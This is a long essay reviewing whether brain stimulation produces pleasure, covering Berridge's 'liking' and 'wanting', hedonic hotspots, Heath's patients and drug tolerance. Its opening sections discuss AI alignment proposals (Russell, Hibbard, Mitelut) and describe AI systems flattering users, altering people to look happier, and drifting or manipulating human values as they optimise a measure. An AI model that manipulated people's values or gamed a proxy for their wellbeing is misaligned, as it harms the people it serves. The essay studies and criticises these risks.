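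How long people use a chatbot is another poor measure of how much it helps them. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time on it were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. This does not prove that the extra use harmed them, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but a company would be wrong to count their hours as a sign of success.

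Flattery is much weaker than direct stimulation of the reward system. A reader has to read and judge a compliment, enjoys it less over time, and can close the window. None of these studies found behaviour like that of Olds's rats, or measured how much pleasure flattery gives. They support the middle step of the argument, in which training makes a measure diverge from the thing it stands for. They are weak evidence for the final step, which requires a machine far more powerful and single-minded than a chatbot.

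### Leaving the machine unsure

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should never be certain what people want. Such a machine would aim to satisfy our preferences but have to learn them from what we say and do, so it would have a reason to ask before acting.

Suppose a machine is deciding whether to implant an electrode in a woman. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would welcome the electrode, which would be worth 10 units to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −30. Operating at once has an expected value of 6 − 12 = −6, and doing nothing has a value of zero. Asking first, and operating only if she agrees, has an expected value of 6, so the machine asks.

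The benefit of asking shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it were 99 per cent sure she would agree, operating at once would be worth 9.6 and asking 9.9, so a small drawback to asking could outweigh the difference. The calculation also holds only if her answer reflects what she wanted all along. If months of persuasion by the machine had led her to say yes, asking would protect her very little.

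### Judging the future by today's values

Hibbard later accepted much of the criticism. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that his 2001 plan could lead a machine to alter people so that they looked happier, and he calls this a form of wireheading. His solution is to have people as they are now judge each possible future. The machine would build a detailed model of every living person, and each model would explore a simulation of each future and score it from 0 to 1. The machine would then aim for the future with the best scores, giving extra weight to the people who scored it lowest.

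If the machine forced electrodes on everyone, people with the electrodes might score their lives at 1, but today's people might score that future at 0.1. If it cured several diseases instead, both groups might say 0.8. A machine that relied on the later scores would choose the electrodes, whereas Hibbard's would choose the cures. He also counts only people who already exist, so the machine has no reason to create new people who are easily pleased. Anyone who dies counts as 0, so killing discontented people never improves the result.

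The proposal would require machines to observe everyone closely, which Hibbard admits is very intrusive. Values also go out of date, and few of us would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries, so he has the machine relearn people's values regularly. But each update would include any changes the machine had caused. It would have no reason to corrupt people's values on purpose, since its current plans depend on the old ones. It could still change them by accident, as a flattering chatbot might, and would then treat the changed values as authoritative.

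This problem may not have a neat solution. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining what a machine should do for people whose preferences change. Each either lets the machine influence people in ways they would not want or makes it too cautious.

### Protecting people's agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a machine would not be safe even if it did exactly what its users intend, because people form their intentions partly in response to the machine. Simple wishes are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a machine that works for our approval will tend to simplify what we want. We may not notice this, since experiments show that people can feel in control of things they do not control.

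They illustrate the argument with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding on average. When the value the person placed on each option drifted at random, the person kept using all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an adviser that knew the person's values, told the truth and recommended whichever option seemed best. Each recommendation also made that option slightly more attractive, by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. In the run they describe, the person ended up choosing one option almost every time.

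Such a small nudge can matter because random changes partly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. After 10,000 random steps of one unit up or down, a value has typically moved about 100 units from where it began. Adding a nudge of 1/200 of a unit to each step, always in the same direction, shifts it by another 50 units in that direction. The result therefore depends on an adviser that keeps pushing the same way and a person who never gets bored or suspicious, though real people often do. The simulated person also ended up with more total reward than before, so a hedonist might call the adviser a success.

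Mitelut and colleagues want machines to protect agency as a separate goal, alongside doing what users ask. They define a person's agency as the total value of the worthwhile goals still open to that person, with a penalty whenever a goal loses value. Without the penalty, if someone had three goals worth 5 each, a machine could raise one to 14 and cut the others to 1 each, and this would count as an improvement from 15 to 16. As a practical start, they suggest checking a machine's advice against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

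Nobody could calculate the effect of every recommendation on everyone's future goals. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems will increasingly have to make these assessments themselves, which would leave people relying on the machines whose influence they are trying to limit. Their definition of agency is also another measure that a strong optimiser might raise by persuading people to value whatever goals were easiest to keep open. Those people could then sincerely report feeling freer than ever.

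## Does stimulating the reward system produce pleasure?

Ng and the people who fear a machine that could stimulate our brains with electrodes agree that current in the right part of the brain would feel wonderful. The main evidence is that animals and people work hard to get it. In the 1990s, Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, began to suspect that many of them craved the current without enjoying it. If he is right, the monkey that pressed its button for years may not have enjoyed the current, and Ng should not envy it.

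### Working for a reward without enjoying it

A rat's lever pressing does not prove that the rat feels pleasure. Under some conditions, people addicted to cocaine will work for an infusion of the drug, and choose it over salt water, even when the dose is too low for them to feel anything. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, discusses this finding alongside an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw smiling faces too briefly to notice them. The volunteers reported no change in mood, yet they poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it than after seeing neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

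Stimulation can also create an appetite for more stimulation. In *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Vasilios Pallikaras and Peter Shizgal describe how thirsty rats in a maze chose between water and current. The rats chose current just after a free burst of it, but water after a long delay. Pallikaras and Shizgal also repeat an unpublished story about macaques that gripped the control for their electrodes so tightly that the experimenter could not pull it away. The monkeys clearly wanted the current, but we can't infer from their grip whether they enjoyed it.

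Scott Alexander, who wrote the LessWrong post *Are wireheads happy?* under the name Yvain, had a similar experience with Pringles. He rarely thinks of them, but after eating one he badly wants another, though his opinion of the taste hasn't changed. He also loved writing a novel but could not make himself sit down and do it. He warns that someone could find a black-market brain surgeon and end up no happier, with only a strong wish to keep the current on.

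Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward. "Wanting", or incentive salience, draws attention to a reward, or a sign of it, and motivates effort to get it. Learning is finding out which events predict others. The quotation marks show that "liking" and "wanting" refer to processes researchers can measure objectively, which may or may not come with a conscious feeling. "Wanting" also differs from a considered wish, so a smoker who has decided to quit can still strongly "want" a cigarette.

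The three parts normally occur together, so a rat that works for sugar also enjoys it and remembers where the sugar was. Electrical current in the brain might produce one part without the others. Olds came to see this difficulty. In his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that it was still unknown whether all these rewards had something like pleasure in common.

### Reading "liking" from a face

To measure "liking" separately, researchers watch what an animal does once the reward is in its mouth. A newborn baby relaxes its face and licks its lips when it tastes something sweet, and grimaces in disgust when it tastes something bitter. Apes, monkeys, rats and mice react in similar ways. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue rhythmically and licks the sides of its mouth, whereas a bitter taste makes it gape and shake its head. The researcher runs the liquid into the rat's mouth through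 a tube, so the rat doesn't have to work for it, and counts each kind of movement on film.

Brainstem circuits produce the basic facial movements, but these are more than reflexes. An animal's reaction to the same taste changes with hunger and after it learns to associate the taste with something unpleasant. The facial reactions therefore seem to reflect how good the taste is to the animal at that moment.

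Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear in rats, doubts that any of this is evidence of feeling. He thinks an emotion is always a conscious experience, and that the best evidence of one is what people tell us, so a rat or a baby may react to sugar and feel nothing. Berridge answers that we cannot be certain what another adult feels either, and that demanding certainty only about animals is a double standard. He adds that talk can mislead, as it did in the 1970s when people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that answered like a therapist, and some thought it sensitive.

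Berridge's reply is a good reason not to dismiss the evidence from rats, but a hedonist cares only about felt pleasure. Berridge believes that "liking" can occur without any feeling, though in people the two usually go together. A treatment that made a rat lick its lips twice as often would therefore be promising, but it would not prove that the rat felt any pleasure, let alone twice as much.

### Dopamine changes effort but not "liking"

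In 1980 the psychologist Roy Wise proposed that the brain turns sensations into pleasure at its dopamine connections. By the mid-1990s he had given up the idea, and Berridge and Kringelbach report that few dopamine researchers still defend it in print.

Animals and people can lose dopamine and still feel pleasure. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the relevant dopamine cells in rats, leaving about 1 per cent of the normal dopamine level, and the rats' faces reacted to sugar as before. People with Parkinson's disease, who have also lost much of their dopamine, rate a sweet taste just as pleasant as other people do. Volunteers who take a dopamine-suppressing drug before cocaine want the cocaine less but enjoy it just as much.

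Extra dopamine can increase the pursuit of rewards without increasing pleasure. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels run faster towards sugar but do not show more "liking" when they taste it. People who take L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, do not report more pleasure. Some patients with Parkinson's disease who take high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine begin to gamble, shop or look at pornography compulsively, and they typically do not describe these activities as intensely pleasant.

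However, cocaine and amphetamine also raise dopamine, and people who take them say they feel wonderful. Berridge and Kringelbach offer two explanations. The drugs may indirectly release the brain's own opioids, which do produce pleasure, or a strong surge of "wanting" may make everything and everyone seem so attractive that people mistake the "wanting" for pleasure.

The first explanation is testable and fits the other evidence. The second is harder to accept, because it lets a theorist dismiss any report of euphoria that conflicts with the theory. A hedonist could reasonably reply that an experience is euphoric if it seems so to the person having it, whatever chemical caused it.

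Berridge and Elliot Valenstein also tested electrodes directly, by stimulating the side of the hypothalamus in rats, a region Olds's animals had worked especially hard to activate. Stimulation there often makes rats eat, and one explanation at the time was that it made food taste better. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but they showed no more "liking" for sugar during stimulation. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads, as if the sugar tasted bitter.

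This is the best evidence that a rewarding electrode can produce "wanting" alone. It is not quite proof, because the current could have felt good in itself while making the food taste worse.

### Which fibres the current excites

Berridge's evidence about dopamine would matter most if electrodes worked entirely by releasing dopamine. The usual account, in which the current reaches dopamine cells through other fibres, implies that they do, but Pallikaras and Shizgal think it is wrong.

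Experimenters have inferred what sort of fibre carries the reward signal by varying the timing of the pulses and measuring how hard rats then work. The fibres recover quickly after each pulse and conduct fast, which suggests that they are thick and insulated with myelin. Most of them run down towards the midbrain. Dopamine fibres, by contrast, are thin and unmyelinated, run upwards, and need much more current to fire.

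To find out whether these fibres act through dopamine cells, Shizgal and his colleagues made rats hold down a lever for a set total time to earn each burst of stimulation. In simplified form, how much of its time a rat devotes to the lever depends on

*R*(*s*) / *p*,

where *s* is the strength of the stimulation, *R*(*s*) is how rewarding that strength is, and *p* is the price in seconds at the lever. *R* rises with *s* but then levels off.

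Because *R* levels off, the experimenters can tell where in the process a drug acts. Suppose weak stimulation is worth 3 to the rat, the strongest is worth 10, and *R* cannot exceed 10. A drug that doubles the signal before the brain computes the reward, giving *R*(2*s*), might raise the value of the weak stimulation to 5 but would leave the strongest at 10. A drug that doubles the reward itself, giving 2*R*(*s*), would raise the two values to 6 and 20, so the rat would do twice as much work even for the strongest stimulation.

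The experimenters used a drug that makes dopamine last longer after cells release it. Some rats worked for light shone on dopamine cells that had been genetically altered to fire when lit, and in these rats the drug acted like the first kind. Other rats worked for current in the medial forebrain bundle. In these rats, the drug acted like the second kind in seven out of ten and like the first kind in none. If the current was rewarding because it made dopamine cells fire, the drug should have acted the same way in both experiments.

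Pallikaras and Shizgal conclude that the sheathed fibres and the dopamine cells influence behaviour by separate routes that converge later. In this model, dopamine still affects how hard a rat works for current, but the current's rewarding effect does not depend on dopamine cells. By 2022 nobody had identified the sheathed fibres or traced where they go.

Their model weakens one argument against pleasure electrodes. If current can be rewarding without dopamine, it might still cause pleasure even if dopamine does not. The model does not weaken the test with sugar and the hypothalamus, because that test used electrodes. It also isn't evidence that the other fibres carry pleasure, because the experiments behind it all measured how long rats were willing to work.

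### Hedonic hotspots

Stimulating some sites in the brain does raise "liking". Berridge calls these sites hedonic hotspots. His group finds them by injecting a tiny amount of a drug into a rat's brain and then giving the rat sugar.

The best-known hotspot is in the nucleus accumbens, near the front and top of its inner part. Berridge and Kringelbach put its volume at about one cubic millimetre, a tenth of the whole accumbens. Injecting opioid drugs there at least doubles a rat's "liking" reactions to sugar. A second hotspot is at the back of the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring structure that receives much of the accumbens' output. Others are in the brainstem and in two areas of the cortex. If hotspots grow in proportion to the brain, each might be about a cubic centimetre in humans.

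Whether an injection produces pleasure depends on both the chemical and the site. Dopamine injected into the accumbens hotspot makes rats keener to eat but does not change their facial expressions of "liking". Opioids injected further back in the accumbens also make rats keener to eat, but halve their "liking" for sugar, so Berridge calls this area a coldspot. The same opioid can double "liking" at one site and halve it at another, so Alexander's summary that dopamine produces wanting and opioids produce liking is too simple.

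The hotspots also depend on one another. Exciting either the accumbens hotspot or the pallidum hotspot activates the other, and if experimenters block opioids at one, stimulating the other no longer raises "liking". Only damage to the pallidum hotspot is known to abolish "liking" for sugar, and rats with this damage react to sugar with disgust. Lobotomy patients in the 1950s kept most of their pleasures, as far as anyone could tell, even though surgeons had disconnected or removed much of the front of their brains.

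The newest hotspot is in the olfactory tubercle, which lies below the accumbens and receives signals about smell. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected 25 rats with three drugs on different days. Thirteen rats had tubes leading to the inner part of the front of the tubercle, and twelve to the outer part. About 25 minutes after each injection, the rats received weakly sweetened water for a minute, and the researchers scored their filmed reactions frame by frame. The table gives "liking" reactions as a percentage of those after an injection of plain fluid.

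| Drug | Inner part | Outer part |
|---|---|---|
| DAMGO, an opioid | 173 | 61 |
| Orexin, a brain chemical linked to appetite | 183 | No clear change |
| Muscimol, which quietens nerve cells | 198 | No clear change |

DAMGO in the inner part also cut the rats' few signs of disgust to 36 per cent of the usual number. The drug changed the activity of cells only within about a quarter of a millimetre of the injection. Murata and Berridge also saw more activity in two distant hotspots, but these increases were not statistically reliable once they corrected for the number of brain regions they compared. They tested only one dose of each drug.

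In people, the evidence that opioids contribute to pleasure comes from blocking them. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave 21 young heterosexual men naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, on one day and a placebo on another. The men had to press a button quickly to see an erotic picture or a picture of money. On naloxone, they rated the most explicit pictures as less pleasant. Naloxone also reduced the response in several reward areas of the brain when such a picture appeared, but not while the men were waiting for it.

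We should expect this timing if opioids matter more for pleasure than for anticipation. But naloxone also made the men less frustrated when they missed an erotic picture, which suggests that they had wanted it less. An earlier experiment in which people only looked at pictures found no effect of naloxone on pleasure. The human results therefore support the link between opioids and pleasure, but they separate pleasure from desire less clearly than the rats' facial reactions do.

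### What Heath's patients did and said

Rats cannot say how stimulation feels, so reports from the few people who have controlled their own electrodes are important evidence. Most of the early reports came from patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University. He usually aimed at what he called the septal area. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that his term covered several structures, including the accumbens and the ventral pallidum, so some of his electrodes may have been close to a hotspot.

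*Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1963), published in *Science*, extended Olds's method from rats to people. Patients in Heath's programme typically had a box with a button, which they pressed eagerly. According to Berridge and Kringelbach, claims that the patients felt pleasure usually came from the experimenters' descriptions rather than the patients' own words.

Heath was more cautious in 1963 than his reputation suggests. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, he described two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an extract from a book by the physiologist José Delgado, evidently describes the same two patients.

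One patient, a man with narcolepsy, carried a stimulator that counted his button presses for seventeen weeks. He pressed the septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him a reason to press it even without pleasure. The other patient, who had epilepsy, also pressed the septal button most. He enjoyed it, and it often gave him sexual thoughts.

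The case of the man with narcolepsy supports both sides. He felt good, which "wanting" alone would not explain. But he also felt that he was approaching something that never arrived, and he grew impatient, which is close to what Berridge and Kringelbach mean by "wanting" without "liking". They compare it to the punishment of Tantalus, who stood hungry and thirsty with food and drink just out of reach.

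Heath's most famous patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and suicidal depression. Heath wanted both to treat him and to change his sexual orientation. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's 1972 report that B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He protested whenever Heath took the unit away. A rate of 1,500 presses in three hours is about one every seven seconds, slower than the first rat in Olds's box.

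Heath wrote that B-19 reported feelings of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, add euphoria, relaxation and confidence, and say they observed these states as well as hearing about them. A passage quoted in BLTC's *Dr Robert Heath* describes "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation".

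Berridge and Kringelbach read the same case differently, noting that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying the current felt pleasant and never describes him smiling or exclaiming at it. The current made him want sex more instead of replacing it, and made him want more current too. Heath himself wrote of a "compulsion to masturbate".

Accounts also conflict on whether septal current can cause an orgasm. The Dish's *Ugly Experiments* (2012) quotes the science writer John Horgan as saying that B-19 "stimulated himself to the point of orgasm" during a pornographic film, which makes it sound as if the electrode caused the orgasm. Scientific American quotes Heath's clearer description, that B-19 became aroused by the film and "masturbated to orgasm". The man with narcolepsy never reached orgasm from the current alone. ZME Science (2013) claims that Heath gave a woman a half-hour orgasm, but a sentence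 in a popular article written decades later is weak evidence for such an unusual event.

Neither interpretation of B-19's case is certain. Heath states that B-19 reported pleasure, and the lack of a quotation is weak evidence against this, since medical papers often summarise what patients say. However, Heath hoped the treatment would work, and B-19 was facing a drug charge when he agreed to take part, so B-19 had reasons to tell Heath what Heath wanted to hear. There is fairly good evidence that stimulation produced some pleasant feeling, because the narcoleptic man also described one. The only evidence for the overwhelming pleasure that Ng expects is one doctor's description of one patient.

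A desire theory of pleasure, such as Heathwood's, holds that a sensation is pleasant because we want it. Even on this theory, pressing 1,500 times does not show that a patient is having a pleasant time, because he may want the next burst without wanting the sensation he has now. The narcoleptic man, for example, wanted to reach a climax and was impatient with his present state because it was not one. We would still need to know whether patients wanted the feeling itself to continue or only wanted to press again.

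### Electrodes for depression and pain

Modern patients with electrodes give much more reliable reports than Heath's did, because their doctors regularly ask about their feelings and have no stake in finding a pleasure centre. Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens in people with severe depression and reported in 2008 that, unlike Heath, they saw no "liking" effects. Most of the patients could not tell whether the current was on.

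The patients developed new wishes. One man noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime from before she became depressed. These effects are small and look like a healthy form of "wanting". Nobody tested whether the stimulation made the cathedral or the bowling more enjoyable.

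Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating Parkinson's disease, had stranger effects in one woman. When doctors switched on the electrode, she acted as though she were in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. An observer on that first day might have concluded that the electrode produced pleasure. Later she went on unrestrained clothes-shopping binges. As the stimulation continued, she grew tense and hostile, and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money.

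Stimulating the medial forebrain bundle is closer to what Olds's rats worked for. When doctors do this for treatment-resistant depression, the current runs continuously and patients do not press anything to get it. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that a substantial proportion of patients improved quickly and stayed better. In some cases, depression returned soon after the current stopped and lifted again when the current resumed.

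Most of this evidence is open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew the treatment was under way. Hope and extra attention can improve depression on their own, so researchers compare real stimulation with a sham, in which the electrodes are in place but carry no current. As of 2022, the longer randomised trials had not found a clear difference between the two, and researchers disagreed about why. The treatment may still work, since the trials were hard to run and the relapses suggest an effect, but the open-label results alone cannot show that it does.

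Even a clear success in treating depression would not show that the current causes pleasure. Depressed people usually rate sugar water as highly as other people do. They differ more in making less effort for a reward and expecting less from it. Current that restored "wanting" could therefore get someone to go bowling, but the pleasure would come from the bowling. Raising dopamine alone does not seem to be enough for this, because stimulants such as amphetamine raise it but do not reliably relieve depression. One company abandoned a stimulant as an additional treatment for depression after two large trials failed.

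Some electrodes relieve pain or distress. Morten Kringelbach has seen patients with chronic pain improve dramatically when doctors switched on electrodes in the midbrain or the anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. Heath says in HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain* that stimulating the septal area stopped the pain of patients with cancer and arthritis. This relief might account for some of what Heath took for pleasure, since most of his patients were very unhappy when he began. For a hedonist, less pain is as good as more pleasure. But relief can only bring a person back to feeling all right, so it supports the proposal for patients in severe pain far better than for the general public.

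### Could a device produce "liking"?

Berridge and Kringelbach claim that most of the published cases of pleasure electrodes do not look very pleasant, but they do not claim that such electrodes are impossible. The hotspots give reason to think that a device could raise real pleasure, though it would have to do more than deliver current.

An electrode stimulates whatever cells are near its tip, while a hotspot responds to particular chemicals. Muscimol works by inhibiting cells, whereas current usually excites them. A pump that delivered an opioid to the right cubic centimetre might work better than an electrode. Light might also work better, if surgeons could make human cells respond to it. In early experiments, light that excited cells in the pallidum hotspot doubled rats' "liking" for sugar.

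The device would also have to be in the right place. In the olfactory tubercle, hotspot and coldspot sites were as little as 0.6 millimetres apart. If human hotspots are a thousand times larger by volume, distances are ten times larger, so the gap might be about 6 millimetres. Surgeons can aim more precisely than that, but nobody has mapped a human hotspot. A pump in a coldspot would weaken the person's pleasures while leaving the desire for them strong.

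The effects of stimulation might also depend on the patient's surroundings. Berridge's group injected certain parts of rats' accumbens with a drug that blocks excitation. In a quiet, dark, familiar room, the rats ate greedily, but with bright lights and loud rock music, the same injection at many of the same sites made them act as if a predator were near. These experiments concerned desire and fear, not "liking", but a device that worked well in a clinic might have different effects at home.

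The hardest question is whether a device could create pleasure or only increase it. Murata and Berridge looked for pleased facial expressions after each injection but before the sugar arrived, and saw none. The effect required both the drug and the taste. If pleasure in general works like this, a "liking" device would resemble the machine Muehlhauser and Helm imagine, which adds a gloss of pleasure to whatever a person is experiencing. Its owner would still need to experience something at least slightly pleasant, and the device alone could not provide a lifetime of bliss.

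But a rat may not lick its lips when its mouth is empty, even if it feels good, so experimenters have also used a test that doesn't depend on licking. They put rats in one place after an opioid injection and in another after a neutral one, and later let them choose where to go. Rats that had received opioids in the accumbens hotspot returned to the place they associated with the drug, even though they had been given no sugar there. Rats injected elsewhere in the inner part of the accumbens did not, even when the injections were at sites where opioids make rats just as eager to eat. This suggests that the drug in the hotspot felt good by itself, and that the rats were not merely "wanting" something.

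A person with an implant that successfully increased pleasure would probably still have cravings, because opioids in the accumbens hotspot raise "wanting" as well as "liking". They might enjoy every meal much more but also find it much harder to stop eating.

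## Does the pleasure last, and can people stop?

Ng and Pearce both claim that electrical stimulation, unlike food or drugs, never loses its effect. Their main evidence is that animals with a lever keep pressing it, and the monkey Ng envied did so for years. But an animal might keep working for stimulation that no longer felt as good, and its mood might fall whenever the current went off. There is good evidence that animals keep working for stimulation, but much less evidence about whether the pleasure stays as strong, and very little about their mood afterwards.

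Ng suggested supplying the machines with electricity for only three hours an evening, so users' mood afterwards matters a great deal to his plan. If their mood were one unit lower than usual during the other 21 hours, the stimulator would have to raise it by more than seven units during those three hours to leave them happier over the whole day.

### What steady pressing shows

A mouse that works for food slows down as it fills up. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) altered dopamine cells in the substantia nigra of mice, a part of the midbrain beside the ventral tegmental area, so that light made the cells fire. They then gave the mice a lever that switched on a laser, and the mice did not slow down. Ng is therefore right that stimulation does not satiate an animal as food does.

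Adaptation is slower than satiation, so testing for it takes weeks. Researchers can test for it with the reward threshold, the weakest current for which a rat will work. The threshold would rise if a rat became tolerant, but in untreated rats it stays much the same over long periods of regular testing. Researchers rely on this stability when they use the threshold to measure how a drug or a rich diet affects the reward system.

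This is better evidence for Ng than years of pressing, but it comes from short sessions. Serge Ahmed, George Koob and colleagues reported in 2002 that the threshold also stayed steady in rats that could take cocaine for an hour a day. Rats with six hours a day took more and more cocaine, and their thresholds rose. A short daily session of stimulation may likewise be too little to produce tolerance, but Ng's three hours could be enough, as could the whole days that some users might prefer.

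The animals' appetite for stimulation also had limits. When Rossi and colleagues changed the number of presses needed to earn a flash of light, the mice changed their rate of pressing to match, as if they were after a certain amount. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) varied the length of stimulation from one burst of light per press to 120. Their mice also adjusted how often they pressed, much as animals do when an experimenter changes the dose of a drug.

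In people, steady pressing can be even harder to interpret. Robert Heath's group found that one early patient pressed a lever at the same rate whether or not it did anything. After they switched the current off, he pressed it as many as 2,000 times and stopped only when they told him to. He had not eaten for seven hours and kept glancing at a tray of food, and he later said he knew he could have stopped to eat. He may have thought the doctors wanted him to press. The first rat in Olds's box, by contrast, soon stopped pressing when the current was off.

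### How a drug loses its effect

Drugs are the best-understood example of a pleasure that fades. Heroin and morphine act on opioid receptors, which reduce the activity of the cells that carry them. Within minutes or hours, a cell chemically tags the occupied receptors, which weakens their signal, and draws some of them inside. Over days, the cell also strengthens the internal chemistry that the drug suppresses. It then works almost normally with the drug present, so the usual dose has little effect. This is called tolerance. If the user stops, the drug no longer suppresses the strengthened chemistry. The cell becomes overactive, and the user goes into withdrawal, with anxiety, sweating and aches. Cocaine works differently, but long-term users tend to have fewer dopamine receptors of one type in their reward areas.

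An electrode avoids the first of these changes because it makes a nerve fibre fire without going through a receptor. But the fibre releases chemicals onto the receptors of the next cells, and those cells can adjust.

In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974), the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that any strong feeling sets off an opposing process in the brain, and that we feel the difference between the two. The opposing process starts and fades slowly, grows with repetition and weakens with disuse. Novice parachutists are usually terrified during a jump and stunned after landing, while experienced ones are only tense beforehand and feel elated for hours afterwards. With pleasure, the good feeling comes first and the bad one follows. If the theory is right, strong pleasure from an electrode would also set off the opposing process, even though it bypasses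 the senses.

Suppose a man's usual mood is 5 and a dose of a drug adds 6. His mood while the drug is working is

5 + 6 − the opposing process,

and once it has worn off, but before the opposing process fades, his mood is 5 minus the opposing process.

| Stage | Opposing process | Mood on the drug | Mood when it wears off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| After some weeks | 3 | 8 | 2 |
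| After heavy daily use | 6 | 5 | −1 |

At first the drug makes him feel wonderful. In the end, the same dose only brings him back to how he felt before he first took it, and without it he feels terrible. But at every stage he feels 6 units better with the drug than without it, so he has as much reason to take it in the last row as in the first. Similarly, a rat might press as steadily as ever for a dose that now left it feeling no better than a rat that had never had any, so years of pressing cannot show that a pleasure has lasted.

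Methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin, illustrates the last row. People on a steady daily dose mostly feel and function normally, although the same dose could kill someone who had never taken opioids.

In *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (2001), the neuroscientist George Koob and his colleague Michel Le Moal argue that heavy users often fail to return to normal between doses. In their account, each new dose arrives before the opposing process has faded, so the set point gradually falls. The reward system becomes less responsive, and the brain releases more of the chemicals involved in stress. If the man's usual mood fell from 5 to 3, his old dose would bring him only to 3. He would need a bigger dose to feel as he did before he took the drug, and that would strengthen the opposing process further. Heavy drug use appears to lower the set point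 that Pearce hopes to raise for life.

Long gaps between doses would let the opposing process weaken, so each dose would keep more of its effect. But an occasional evening of euphoria adds little to a year, and taking the drug often enough to fill the year would destroy most of the euphoria. Drugs that produce intense pleasure are therefore a poor route to lasting happiness, even if they are cheap, legal and pure. Electrodes would be better only if stimulation provoked a smaller opposing process. The steady thresholds suggest that short sessions do not provoke one as large as drugs do, at least in rats.

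### How craving can grow while pleasure does not

Spacing out doses may not prevent craving. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson think that repeated doses of many drugs sensitise the dopamine system, making it react more strongly to the drug and to anything the user associates with it, such as a street corner or a friend's voice. This sensitisation, the opposite of tolerance, can come from spaced doses as well as constant ones. Since dopamine drives "wanting" much more than "liking", a person can crave a drug more each year while enjoying it no more, or even less. The change can outlast withdrawal by months or years, which would explain why people go back to the drug after they no longer feel ill.

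Part of the explanation may lie in how the brain learns. Dopamine cells respond most to rewards that are better than expected, and the size of the surprise determines how much the expectation then rises:

new expectation = old expectation + *k* × surprise,

where *k* is the speed of learning. Suppose a piece of cheese is worth 10 to a mouse and *k* is one half. The first piece is a surprise of 10 and raises the expectation to 5. The second is a surprise of 5 and raises it to 7.5. The surprise soon shrinks to almost nothing, and the expectation settles at 10. A drug, by contrast, forces dopamine into the accumbens however well the animal expected it. If that counts as a surprise of at least 4 every time, then the expectation rises by at least 2 with every dose and never settles.

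In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by measuring dopamine in the accumbens of mice. The mice pressed one lever for a drop of fatty liquid and another for brief stimulation of their dopamine cells with light. A different signal announced each lever. As the mice learned, the burst of dopamine moved from the fat to the signal that predicted it. The signal for the light also came to trigger dopamine, but the surge from the light itself never disappeared.

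The rest of the results fit the idea less well. The cue for brief stimulation did not come to dominate, and on average it triggered less dopamine than the cue for fat. Dopamine also dipped when the stimulation failed to arrive, so the mice had learned to expect it after all. So an artificial reward evidently doesn't have to cause runaway craving in every animal that receives it.

Rats can come to want something that hurts. *The Erotic Button*, an essay on addiction, describes an experiment in which David Nguyen and Berridge put an electrified metal rod in a rat's cage. A rat that touches the rod usually buries it under its bedding. The experimenters used light to stimulate part of the brain involved in "wanting" each time a rat came near the rod. These rats kept going back for more shocks, and some chewed on the rod. They ignored a lever that would have given them the same stimulation without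 pain. Once the stimulation ended, they buried the rod, as rats usually do.

### Rats that starved

The belief that rats will starve to death for brain stimulation comes in large part from an experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy (1965). Their rats could eat for only one hour a day, during which one lever delivered food and another delivered current. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour pressing the lever for current and ate so little that they starved, whereas rats with electrodes in the septal area ate enough to live.

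Spies reported a similar difference the same year. Rats with electrodes in the part of the hypothalamus then known as the feeding centre chose current over food even after long deprivation, but rats with rewarding electrodes elsewhere did not. He suggested that the current imitated the signal of having eaten. If so, the rats starved because they did not feel hungry, rather than because the current was more pleasant than food. But this explanation is doubtful, because current in the same region often makes rats eat.

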